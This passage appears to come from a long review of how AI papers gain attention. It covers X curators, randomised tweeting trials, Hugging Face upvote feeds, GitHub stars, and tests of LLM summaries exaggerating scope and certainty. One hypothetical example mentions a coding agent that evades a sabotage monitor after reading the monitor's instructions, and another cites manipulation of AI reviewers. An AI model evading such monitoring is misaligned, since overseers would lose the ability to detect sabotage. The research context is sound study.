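Suppose 60% of shared papers are highly cited and 52% have high review scores, compared with 45% and 50% of the matched papers. The estimate is then (60 − 52) − (45 − 50) = 13 percentage points, which is the shared papers' 15-point lead in citations minus their 2-point lead in review scores.

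With the real data, before the correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points, in the top quarter by 16, and in the top tenth by 9. The correction shrank these effects, but they remained statistically significant whichever cutoffs the team used for high citations and high review scores.

The correction works only if hidden advantages affect citations and reviews by the same amount, and hype probably doesn't. A paper with a striking demo might appeal to AK and to the people who later cite it without impressing reviewers. Suppose 10 of the 15 points in the example came from hype, and the papers would have had those citations without any post. The true effect of sharing would then be only 3 points, but the formula would still give 13. Weissburg and colleagues list hype among the factors they couldn't measure, but when they explain why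 reviews are a suitable comparison, they mention quality, contribution and the authors' experience.

The formula can also underestimate the effect. Curators often share papers before a conference has accepted them, so a reviewer may already have seen the post and been impressed by the reaction. Subtracting the reviews would then remove part of the real effect. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle the question of cause without a randomised trial.

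### Any tweet compared with none

In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) estimated that tweets from anyone brought computer science papers 44.4 extra citations over five years, give or take 8, and physics papers 6.9, give or take 3.5. These gains amount to 58% of the average paper's citations in computer science and 29% in physics.

The computer science estimate comes from 18,113 papers, mostly from leading conferences and none published after 2017. The team built one statistical model to predict a paper's citations and another to predict whether anyone would tweet about it. Combining the two gives a correct estimate if either model is right, provided the data include everything that affects both tweets and citations. The data included the authors' records, the conference, the subfield and the date, but no direct measure of how good or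 exciting each paper was.

In computer science, the estimated effect of tweets grew over the first four years after publication, while in physics it barely changed. Bagchi and colleagues think word of mouth matters more in computer science, with early readers citing a paper and so bringing it to others' attention. Computer science papers also gained 28.4 more citations if one of their authors had tweeted about them than if only other people had. The physics data showed no clear benefit of this kind.

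They also looked at citations that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar classifies as highly influential, meaning that the citing paper seems to draw heavily on the cited one. They expected promotion to matter less for these citations, but in computer science it raised them by 68% of the average. So the extra citations don't seem to be mostly passing mentions. However, the same pattern would appear if people had chosen more important papers to tweet about.

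There are two reasons to suspect that 44.4 is too high. First, the team controlled for the number of followers of everyone who had tweeted about a paper. That number is always zero for an untweeted paper, so it almost determines whether a paper was tweeted about, which is what the second model was meant to predict. Given one tweeted and one untweeted paper, that model correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. When two groups are this easy to distinguish, few papers in one are comparable to any in the other, and the estimate depends heavily on the models' assumptions.

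The other is timing, because the study counted a paper as tweeted if anyone had ever tweeted about it. Most tweets come within a day or two of publication, but some people tweet about a paper because it is already well known. The full dataset spans 34 years, so some of its papers are older than Twitter. Any tweets about those papers came after the five years in which the study counted their citations.

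### What happened when researchers tweeted papers at random

Randomised trials avoid these problems. Several groups have drawn lots to decide which papers to promote, although none of them used papers about AI.

| Field | Papers promoted / not promoted | Followers | Average citations, promoted / not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 65 / 65 | 403 on Twitter and 140 on Facebook at the start | 4.1 / 3.7 after at least two years |
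| Thoracic surgery | 56 / 56 | About 53,000 across all accounts | Gains of 3.1 / 0.7 in one year (disputed) |
| Neurosurgery | 89 / 88 | 3,471 in 2023, probably fewer during the trial | 5.4 / 7.1 after two years |
| Ecology and other life sciences | 110 / 440 | 15,257 per account at the start, on average | 13.4 / 12.0 after three years |

The public health trial, which first reported results in 2016, promoted papers from one journal in a blog post and on Twitter and Facebook. Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later?*, followed the papers for longer and still found no significant difference in downloads or citations. After adjusting for time since publication, they estimated that promotion raised citations by 16%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 12% loss to a 54% gain. Tweets about their first report reached accounts with up to a million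 followers in total, but the report had only six citations two years after publication.

Tweeting from an account with 403 followers is a weak test of social media's effect on citations. The thoracic surgery trial had a much larger audience and reported a much larger effect. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021) had one member of a surgeons' network tweet four papers a day for two weeks, while the other members retweeted them. A year later, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations and the others 0.7.

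Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, was suspicious of such a large effect. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he wrote that the surgeons didn't say which database their citations came from and ignored his requests for the data. He could find tweets about only 23 of the 56 papers, although the surgeons later released a list of all 56. Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), he reported that after about 2.4 years the tweeted papers averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list also contained 16 editorials, even though the trial was supposed to include only original research.

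The surgeons stood by their results, replying that the raw data were their intellectual property and that nobody could recreate citation counts from a different date. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, pointed out that citations don't disappear, and a year-by-year check showed no advantage for the tweeted papers at any stage. His counts may have started from a different date than theirs, so he hasn't quite proved them wrong, but an effect that nobody else can find in public citation records should be given little weight.

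A larger trial in cardiology randomised 694 papers and reported 12% more citations for those it promoted on Twitter. It also made the promoted papers free to read for 24 hours, which may explain part of the increase. The Scholarly Kitchen's *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022) calculated that a trial of this size had only a 15% chance of detecting a real difference of one citation per paper. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, which may be why an earlier report from the same project put the gain at 43%.

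*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the best of the trials. Its 11 authors were life scientists with large followings for their fields. Each chose a journal and, in each of ten rounds, tweeted one randomly chosen new paper from it and didn't tweet four others. They wrote the tweets in their usual style and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

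In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. After three years, the tweeted papers had appeared in about twice as many tweets as the others. But they had only 12% more citations on Google Scholar and 7% more in Web of Science, a more selective database, and neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues estimated that they would have needed to tweet at least 330 papers to confirm a 12% gain and 770 to confirm a 7% gain.

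They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect tweets to detectably increase citations, and that papers with many tweets have many citations because they are good papers. The first conclusion seems right for their fields. The second is too strong, because the trial couldn't detect a 12% gain and so doesn't rule one out.

Two smaller trials also found no citation benefit. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (Vieli, Battilana and colleagues, 2024), a journal's official account posted once about each chosen paper. The promoted papers received slightly fewer citations than the rest, probably by chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* compared 80 promoted papers with 82 others. The promoted papers got more online attention, but there was no significant difference in citations after about a year.

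### Why the studies disagree

The median citation count for AK's papers was 71% higher than for their matches, and Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of tweets in computer science at 58%. Excluding the disputed thoracic surgery trial, the randomised trials suggest anywhere from no effect to a gain of 10% to 20%.

Small samples can't explain all of this. A trial can be too small to detect a 10% gain but large enough to detect a 60% one. The upper end of the public health trial's range was 54%. A rough calculation from Branch and colleagues' published figures suggests that their results would be hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about a third.

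The audiences were probably very different, though. The average tweet in the life sciences trial got 2,973 views and sent 18 people to the paper. According to the researchers, Twitter users with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science, and members of the public don't write papers. Melissa Márquez, one of the 11, told Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024) that scientists seem to use social media more to spread findings than to discover new ones in their own area. Machine-learning researchers may be an exception, since many of AK's followers probably write AI papers and use the account to decide what to read.

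Some evidence suggests that visibility matters more when the audience is mostly potential citers. Most readers of arXiv's daily astrophysics list were potential citers, and Haque and Ginsparg found that papers listed first by accident were cited more.

The studies also compared different amounts of promotion. Papers that Branch and colleagues did not tweet still received about 12 tweets each from other people, so the trial mostly measured the effect of one more tweet. Bagchi and colleagues compared papers that had at least one tweet with papers that had none. The first few tweets about a paper may well matter more than later ones.

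Promotion may also work better for some papers than others. The trials promoted papers at random, including ones that few people would have wanted to read, whereas AK and Komatsuzaki promote papers they expect people to like. Vieli and colleagues suggest that promoting selected papers may work where promoting everything doesn't, because hand-picked papers in their journal's earlier campaign had drawn more views and downloads. That campaign wasn't randomised, so the hand-picked papers may have been more popular anyway. But if the suggestion is right, the trials and the study of AK and Komatsuzaki could both be roughly correct about the papers they examined.

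The remaining explanation, which is probably part of the answer, is that the studies without randomisation mistook self-selection for an effect of visibility. Tweets and citations are correlated in almost every field that researchers have examined, and in the fields where someone ran a trial, most of that correlation seems to have come from differences between the papers themselves. AI is unlikely to be completely different. A post from a large account probably brings an AI paper some extra citations, but the 58% and 71% figures are better read as upper limits than as estimates.

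A curator could measure the effect of posts on citations much more precisely by shortlisting papers worth sharing and posting a random half. All the papers would have the same appeal to the curator, and the posts would reach the curator's real audience. At five papers a day, an account like AK's could include more papers in a few months than all of these trials combined.

### The case for curators, and the worry about them

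Weissburg and colleagues wrote their study as an argument in favour of curators. Conferences now accept thousands of papers, and many are out of date by the time the conference takes place. Someone who picks out a handful every day does a job similar to a journalist's within hours. The researchers also found few signs that this lowers standards, since the chosen papers had review scores about as good as those of their matches. Even if a post brought no extra citations, it could save thousands of people from searching.

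They also worry about leaving the choice to so few people. Only two accounts met their criteria, and AK shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so someone who followed both would get less variety than it might seem. Some researchers also appeared repeatedly, with AK sharing 85 papers by Sergey Levine and 82 by Furu Wei.

Both curators also consistently favoured papers from American institutions between 2018 and 2021, even though the American share of AI papers in online repositories was falling and China's was growing. This comparison is rough because many papers had no usable affiliation, and a researcher working in Europe for an American company could count as American. Weissburg and colleagues don't accuse either curator of bias, but they ask influential accounts to share a wider range of topics, authors and institutions. That request puts a lot of responsibility on volunteers and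 wouldn't increase their small number. AK also reaches readers through a daily feed of papers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

None of these studies analyzes safety papers separately. The papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared include some on related subjects, such as *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, but Weissburg and colleagues give no separate estimate for them. They also didn't record whether a paper reported a success or a failure, so their data can't show whether the two curators preferred simple positive results, or whether a post increases citations more for papers reporting that a method works than for papers reporting that it doesn't.

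The effect on safety papers could be larger or smaller than on AI papers in general. Authors who aren't part of the safety forums and newsletters may be able to reach the readers of those outlets only through a post from a general AI account. A paper from a well-known safety group would probably appear on LessWrong or in a newsletter within days anyway, so the same post would add less.

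## Upvote-ranked daily paper feeds, 2023 to 2026

AK (Ahsen Khaliq) is also the main curator of Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a page that lists new AI papers and lets users vote for them. Wolf and Ríos (2026), in *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?*, counted 6,524 papers on the page in 2025. Someone who follows AK on X and also reads Daily Papers is relying partly on the same person's judgement in both places.

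### How papers get onto the page

Other users can also add papers once they have claimed one, which means Hugging Face has linked their account to it as an author's. Hugging Face (2024) explained in a guide to the page that they can then submit other people's papers as well as their own. AIRobotZ asked on the site whether authors could post papers without an official review and how anyone could then confirm their quality. According to the reply, the submitter needed a claimed paper that had already featured on the site, and the new paper had to be no more than seven days old. The reply didn't mention anyone checking the research.

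According to a January 2025 request for a new Hugging Face programming feature, users also couldn't submit papers at weekends or submit the same paper twice, and had a daily submission limit. The age limit for papers may have changed since then, because a user's question in Hugging Face's *[FEEDBACK] Daily Papers* implies a 14-day window.

The same feature request makes an arXiv number compulsory, so a safety result that exists only as a company report or a LessWrong post probably can't appear in the feed. Someone has to submit an arXiv paper to the feed within a week or two. That is plenty of time for a team that promotes its own work, but it may be too short for a paper whose importance takes longer to recognise.

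Some papers miss the feed through administrative accidents. In *My paper was indexed successfully but never appeared on the Daily Papers*, Lance1573 described a paper that had its own page, an author who had claimed it and several upvotes, but never reached the daily list. The person who replied found no internal notification of the claim and thought the team might never have received it.

Once a paper is on the list, upvotes move it towards the top. Hugging Face describes an upvote as a way to recommend a paper and support its author, so an upvote from a colleague offering congratulations counts as much as one from a stranger who has read the paper closely. The page had over 12,000 subscribers by September 2024. Its vote counts also appear on other services, such as Daily Paper Cast, an audio digest that displays the number of upvotes next to each paper it covers.

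Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to software implementing them, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Its visitors now land on Trending Papers, a second list on Hugging Face, as an updated guide notes (Hugging Face, 2025).

### What 35 months of votes look like

*Paper Espresso*, by Mingzhe Du and three colleagues in Singapore, is both a tool and a study of the Daily Papers feed. The tool collects the feed's papers and uses Google's Gemini to summarise them and label their topics. Between May 2023 and April 2026 it processed 13,388 papers, about 2–3% of everything on arXiv. The monthly number rose from 259 at the start to a peak of 923 in October 2025.

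Upvotes were spread very unevenly across papers. The median paper received 13 upvotes, and the mean was 23.4. One paper in ten received more than 52, and the most popular received 664.

Large language models were the most common topic, with 13.6% of the papers, but they didn't get the most votes per paper. Papers on pre-training strategies had a median of 55 votes, and papers on agents that operate a computer had a median of 38. New topics appeared throughout the period, up to 408 in a month, and the diversity of topics stayed about the same.

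*Paper Espresso* also measured how quickly topics rise and fall. For each topic with at least 15 papers, the team calculated its monthly share of the feed. The median topic took eight months to peak and then one month to fall to half its peak share. A few declined more slowly, including instruction tuning (training models to follow instructions), which took seven months to halve. Du and colleagues conclude that researchers need to hear about topics promptly and that annual surveys may arrive too late.

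The one-month figure probably exaggerates how fast interest fades. Suppose a topic averages two papers a month, with no trend. Sooner or later it will have five in one month by chance, and that month becomes its peak. The next month is likely to have about two again, so the topic gets a half-life of one month even though interest in it never changed. This must affect many small topics to some degree. A topic's share can also fall while the number of papers about it rises, as happened with language models.

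### Do uneven votes show that the ranking works?

Du and colleagues argue that ranking by upvotes is a practical way to select papers because votes are concentrated on the top 10%, which they say separates high-impact work from the rest. They argue that the ranking would be meaningless if every paper received about the same number of votes.

The first half of the argument is right, since if every paper had 13 votes, the votes would not help readers choose what to read. But uneven votes can also come from people copying one another. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict when listeners could see earlier download counts.

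In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated that experiment with papers, using AI agents in place of people. Each of 1,000 fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, received the titles and abstracts of 114 articles from a leading economics journal and chose which ones to read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten groups of 100. In five groups, each agent could see how many earlier agents in its group had picked each paper.

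The choices were very unequal even without visible counts, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.75. Visible counts raised the average to 0.84. Agents who saw the counts also chose fewer papers each, 14.3 on average compared with 17.3. Their five groups together left 41 of the 114 papers unread, compared with 24 in the other groups.

In a second experiment, Chupilkin started randomly chosen papers with five fake selections. Later agents picked these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% in groups where the same papers started from zero.

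So a lopsided vote count can come from shared taste, copying, or both, and we can't tell which from its shape. Chupilkin's first experiment is somewhat reassuring for Du and colleagues, because the overall order of the papers was almost the same with and without visible counts. Copying may mostly exaggerate the lead of papers that would have led anyway. However, the fake selections went to papers of middling popularity and made a large difference to them. The size of that difference may not carry over to Hugging Face, where users are not copies of one model and see more than a count.

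Daily Papers prints the authors' names under each title, and an organisation that submits a paper gets its name on the paper's page. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) looked at about 13,000 papers and found that company papers had more than twice the average online attention score of papers from other groups. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) argues that a vote count amplifies this kind of advantage, because voters see who wrote a paper and famous authors attract votes whatever the quality of the work.

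Final vote totals are not enough to separate copying from independent agreement. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) measures herding by comparing, for each vote, how likely the voter is to side with the majority so far and how likely they are to go against it. This method requires the tally at the time of each vote. It also requires downvotes, and Daily Papers has only an upvote button. Hugging Face could test for copying more simply by hiding the counts and shuffling the list for a random group of users, then comparing the papers they upvote most with everyone else's.

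### A taste for novelty is different from a taste for success

The best evidence about what voters like concerns novelty. *Paper Espresso* scores each paper by how unusual its combination of topics is, using a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of papers with topic a, and P(a, b) is the share with both topics. If 10% of papers are about diffusion models (which generate images) and 10% are about reinforcement learning, we would expect 1% to be about both by chance. If only 0.25% are, the PMI is log₂(0.25% / 1%), or −2. A paper's novelty score is the negative of the average PMI across all its pairs of topics, so this pair scores 2. A pair that appears together more often than by chance gets a negative score.

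Papers with the most novel topic combinations had twice the median upvotes of papers with conventional ones. But the score captures only one kind of novelty. Suppose two new topics appear together on one paper out of 10,000 and on no others. Their PMI would be about 13, so the paper would count as extremely conventional. The team also calculated the probabilities from all three years of data, so a combination that was new in 2023 but common by 2025 would look conventional too.

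The result is better described as a preference for papers that connect established topics in unusual ways. It could have other causes, such as better-known teams writing more of these papers, or the papers coming from later years, when more people were voting.

None of this shows that voters prefer good news, because a paper can combine topics in an unusual way and still report a failure. Basu's *Interpretability without actionability* found that four interpretability methods corrected only a minority of medical errors, but it would plausibly score as novel because it combines interpretability with medicine.

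The top papers on Hugging Face's lists appear to report positive results. On November 24, 2026, its *Trending Papers* page listed 50 papers, and nearly all of the short descriptions presented a working tool, model or method. One partial exception was a paper on whether GPT-6 Astra had "achieved embodied intelligence", which reported both high performance on robotic tasks and shortcomings in real use.

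Most AI papers are positive before any feed ranks them. Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022), in *Did AI get more negative recently?*, trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether it builds on earlier work and improves on it (a positive stance) or argues that earlier methods, datasets or tests are flawed (a negative one). Of about 39,000 papers on machine learning and language processing up to 2021, the model rated about 24,100 as very positive and 69 as very negative. A random sample of 50 of these papers would probably include no very negative ones. A feed full of positive papers may therefore only reflect what researchers write.

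Beese and colleagues also found that papers with a negative stance received more citations than positive or neutral papers from the same year. Very negative papers were also more likely to get into conferences. Their authors had lower h-indices than others, which counts against the team's suspicion that prominent authors might write more of the negative papers and attract more citations anyway, perhaps because their papers are better.

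This counts against a simple preference for success, although citing a paper is different from upvoting it. It is also weak evidence about most negative results in the sense used here. Beese and colleagues give the example of a study showing that a language model's near-human score on a reasoning test came entirely from exploiting statistical cues in the test data. That criticism is clear and surprising, whereas a paper reporting that a new safety method does no better than a simpler one is much duller and may not criticise anyone else's work.

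Readers may like surprises, which could explain both findings. That would help alarming results and striking critiques as much as breakthroughs, and leave unsurprising failures at the bottom. This is a guess, since neither study set out to test it.

A proper test would have to check whether papers with negative results are less likely to reach the feed than other papers posted to arXiv in the same week. It would also have to check whether those that reach it get fewer votes than positive papers on the same topic from similar institutions. Much of the data is already public. *daily papers enriched*, for example, lists papers from the feed with their votes, code links and associated models. Someone would still need to label what each paper found and collect a comparison group from outside the feed.

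### Safety and interpretability papers

The published analysis of the feed contains very little about safety. *Paper Espresso* sorts topics into the phases of the Gartner hype cycle, in which a technology goes from inflated expectations through disillusionment to steady use. It places mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, on the final "plateau of productivity". Large language models and diffusion models are in the "trough of disillusionment", and AI agents are at the peak of inflated expectations.

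The "plateau" category collects every topic that doesn't fit one of the other four, so interpretability's placement there isn't a judgement that the field has matured. The classification uses only a topic's share of papers over time and doesn't measure whether the methods work. A reader who took the label at face value could conclude that interpretability's main problems are solved. The study gives no vote figures for interpretability or for safety papers as a group.

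Its closest finding to an alignment trend concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the feed's reinforcement learning papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that researchers mostly used to improve models' reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Interest in training models on human preferences may have fallen, or researchers may have kept working on it while a much larger group started working on reasoning.

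Individual safety-related papers can get many upvotes. One study of how persuasive wording can manipulate AI reviewers of scientific papers had 39 upvotes when Daily Paper Cast covered it, three times the feed's median. One case can't show how safety-related papers usually do, but *Paper Espresso* has released its topic labels and vote counts, so anyone could compare safety papers with the rest.

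None of the 50 papers on Trending Papers on one day in November was mainly about safety. If the list had matched the 8.3% share of safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences in 2026, it would have had about four. But this is only one day's list, and at least 16 of its papers were more than a year old, from a time when safety papers were less common. The oldest, from 2019, describes Hugging Face's software library for language models. Others describe systems for running models more cheaply or for reading scanned documents.

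### Votes, GitHub stars and later citations

Old papers about popular software presumably stay on that list because people still use the software. Votes on the day of publication seem to matter less. In *huggingface top papers*, a dataset of papers that have trended, *WebDancer* had at most 33 upvotes but had trended 398 times, while *DINOv3* had 284 upvotes and had trended 346 times. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, *WebDancer* had about twice as many stars (roughly, public bookmarks) as *DINOv3*.

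GitHub stars are a fairly good early sign of a paper's later citations. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, linked 558,000 AI papers to 444,000 GitHub repositories (software projects) that mentioned arXiv in their README files (introductory pages). They trained models to predict how many citations each paper would have a year after publication. They then tested the models on 94,525 newer papers by counting how many of the 1,000 most cited were in each model's predicted top 1,000.

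The comparison model used the citations a paper had received so far and its authors' records. Adding GitHub activity raised the share of top papers identified by up to 12 percentage points, or about 120 more of the 1,000. GitHub activity helped most one to two weeks after publication, when papers have few citations, and it was then more informative than the authors' records. Citations became the better predictor as they accumulated.

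Guandalino and colleagues also compared how well stars and Twitter likes predicted a paper's citations a year later. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In data from 2019, it was 0.26 for stars and −0.10 for likes. Leaving out papers with no likes raised the figure for likes to only 0.04. This isn't a fair test of how Twitter works for AI researchers now, because bots had written more than half of the original tweets. The team removed the 30 most active bots, but others may have remained.

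For papers from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between stars and citations was higher, at 0.37. But the team counted all the stars on a single day in June 2025, when the oldest papers were already a year old and had been gathering stars and citations over the same period. Part of the 0.37 therefore doesn't measure how well stars predict later citations.

No one seems to have tested Hugging Face votes in the same way. They might predict citations better than Twitter likes did, because Hugging Face's users are mostly people who work with AI models. But they might do worse than GitHub stars, because an upvote takes one click and often comes on the day a paper appears, whereas a star at least suggests that someone looked at the code. Upvotes and stars are both easy to manipulate, and Guandalino and colleagues warn that GitHub activity gives a rough ranking of many papers, not an accurate assessment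 of any one of them.

### What a signal tied to code could miss

If feeds rely more on stars or working software, conceptual safety work and negative results may get less attention. This is an inference, and no study has tested it on safety papers.

Developers who run coding agents might want to install the monitor from the earlier example, which catches 92% of planted sabotage, and they would star its repository. A second team might show that the monitor catches far less sabotage once the agent has read the monitor's instructions. That team could also release its code, but few people would build a product on it. A third paper might have no software to star because it only argues that no monitor of this kind can be trusted with much more capable agents, yet it could be the most important of the three.

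Guandalino and colleagues found that almost all of the most cited 1% of AI papers appeared in some GitHub repository within a year. They point out that removing the papers that didn't appear in one would cut 23% of AI papers and almost no high-impact work. This filter couldn't work on the day of publication, when nobody knows which papers will go unmentioned. More importantly for safety, "high-impact" here means highly cited. If conceptual safety papers are common among the 23% and collect few citations, removing them would barely affect the filter's measured accuracy.

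Hugging Face also has an interest in papers that come with models or datasets to download. *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026) describes using AI agents to find new papers and encourage their authors to move models and datasets to the company's site. There is no evidence that the company changes the vote ranking to favour such papers, but its staff have more reason to look for them than for theoretical papers.

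The disadvantage is unlikely to apply to all safety research. Benchmarks, monitoring tools and interpretability libraries are all software, and a critique of a popular benchmark can come with a corrected version that people want to use. Papers without code can also be credited with GitHub stars, because Guandalino and colleagues counted any repository that mentioned a paper, which would include reading lists. A purely conceptual paper could therefore be credited with thousands of stars that people gave to a well-known AI safety reading list.

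## What written AI summaries leave out, 2025 to 2026

A feed shows only a title and a sentence or two about each paper, which a language model may have written. Researchers also ask chatbots to summarise papers they don't have time to read. Tests of these summaries show what tends to change when a model describes a finding, but most have used medical and other scientific papers, so their figures don't apply directly to AI safety.

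### How summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts from 200 articles in leading medical and general science journals, and the other 600 covered 100 full-length medical articles.

They wanted to know whether the summaries overgeneralised, so they looked for three features in the conclusions of each text:

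- Generic statements, which describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they apply to. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- The present tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee does not significantly increase them, which sounds like a fact about coffee in general.
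- Advice. One abstract described results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet for such patients.

A text with at least one of these features counted as "generalized", and any other text as "restricted". Two people coded all the texts. A third coded 100 of the texts without knowing which ones a model had written, and mostly agreed with the first two.

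The abstract of one diabetes trial reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group, leaving out the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison.

Peters and Chin-Yee scored each model by counting its generalized summaries and subtracting the number of original abstracts that were already generalized. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalized. Llama 3.3 produced 93 generalized summaries of them when asked to be accurate, so it added 73. The table gives the number added per 100 medical abstracts for the six models that they tested with three prompts.

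| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's headline range of 26–73% comes from ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek. The other four models got only the simple request. Llama 2 added 31, ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 20, while Claude 2 produced one fewer than the abstracts contained.

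Asking for accuracy made generalized summaries more common for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they haven't tested this. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries. One broad statement was enough for a summary to count as generalized, so longer summaries had more chances to qualify, and the analysis didn't correct for length.

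For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from three of the models with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have, which is just over twice as many. These experts may be more careful than most people who write about science. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate.

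### Is a broader claim a mistake?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measured wording without checking whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually guarded, so nearly any natural paraphrase of them counts as an error. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and scientists often make much broader claims in their discussion sections.

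Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some of the broader claims may be justified. They used the original text as the standard because people who ask for a summary of a paper want to know what its authors claimed. That standard seems right for a feed or a digest, where a reader can't tell whether a broad claim came from the researchers or the model.

How much harm the broader wording does depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret generic statements about research. Laypeople rated the findings as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. A safety researcher who reads "this method makes models more honest" may mentally add "in the models they tested", but a newcomer may not, nor may an AI system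 that uses the summary to decide which papers to recommend.

The coding also suits medicine better than machine learning. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion, and only 20 of those were medical. The other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science journals, where a summary could hardly add a generalization. Machine-learning papers usually describe their results in the present tense, as in "our method outperforms previous ones", so most of their abstracts would probably count as generalized too. A summary of a safety paper could then be coded as adding no generalization even if it left out every limit on the finding. The dulaglutide example is a better guide to what could go wrong. The equivalents of its dose and duration in a safety paper are the models tested and the artificial setting.

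All ten models are now out of date, and four were already old when the study finished in March 2025. In an informal test, Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. With the simple request, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 added fewer generalised conclusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so there is little reason to expect the problem to grow with each new model, though the study's comparison of older and newer models might suggest it.

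### Changes in certainty

A summary can keep a finding's scope and still make it sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for this in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked the models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also asked the models to rewrite the scientific sentences as if for The New York Times and the medical ones for a patient.

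They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each rewrite with its original. It saw the two texts as "A" and "B", without being told which was the original, and judged which one stated the main finding with more certainty. It then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites that differ from their originals in either direction:

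CD = (rewrites that sound more certain + rewrites that sound less certain) / all rewrites

To check the method, Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. People found the task difficult and agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4 mini did at least as well as a typical person. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's.

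Errors by the judge could still inflate the totals, because any apparent shift counts as distortion. Random errors are less likely to explain a large gap between the number of rewrites that sound more certain and the number that sound less certain.

The models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 37.5% to 64% of cases when they simply paraphrased them, and in 44.3% to 75.3% of cases in the news task. By the same measure, journalists' own versions of these findings differed from the originals in 23.9% of cases. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists were writing real articles and may have had more context, but it suggests that the models weren't just imitating ordinary science news.

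Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on the news task. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed in each direction.

| Model | Any change | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
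| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

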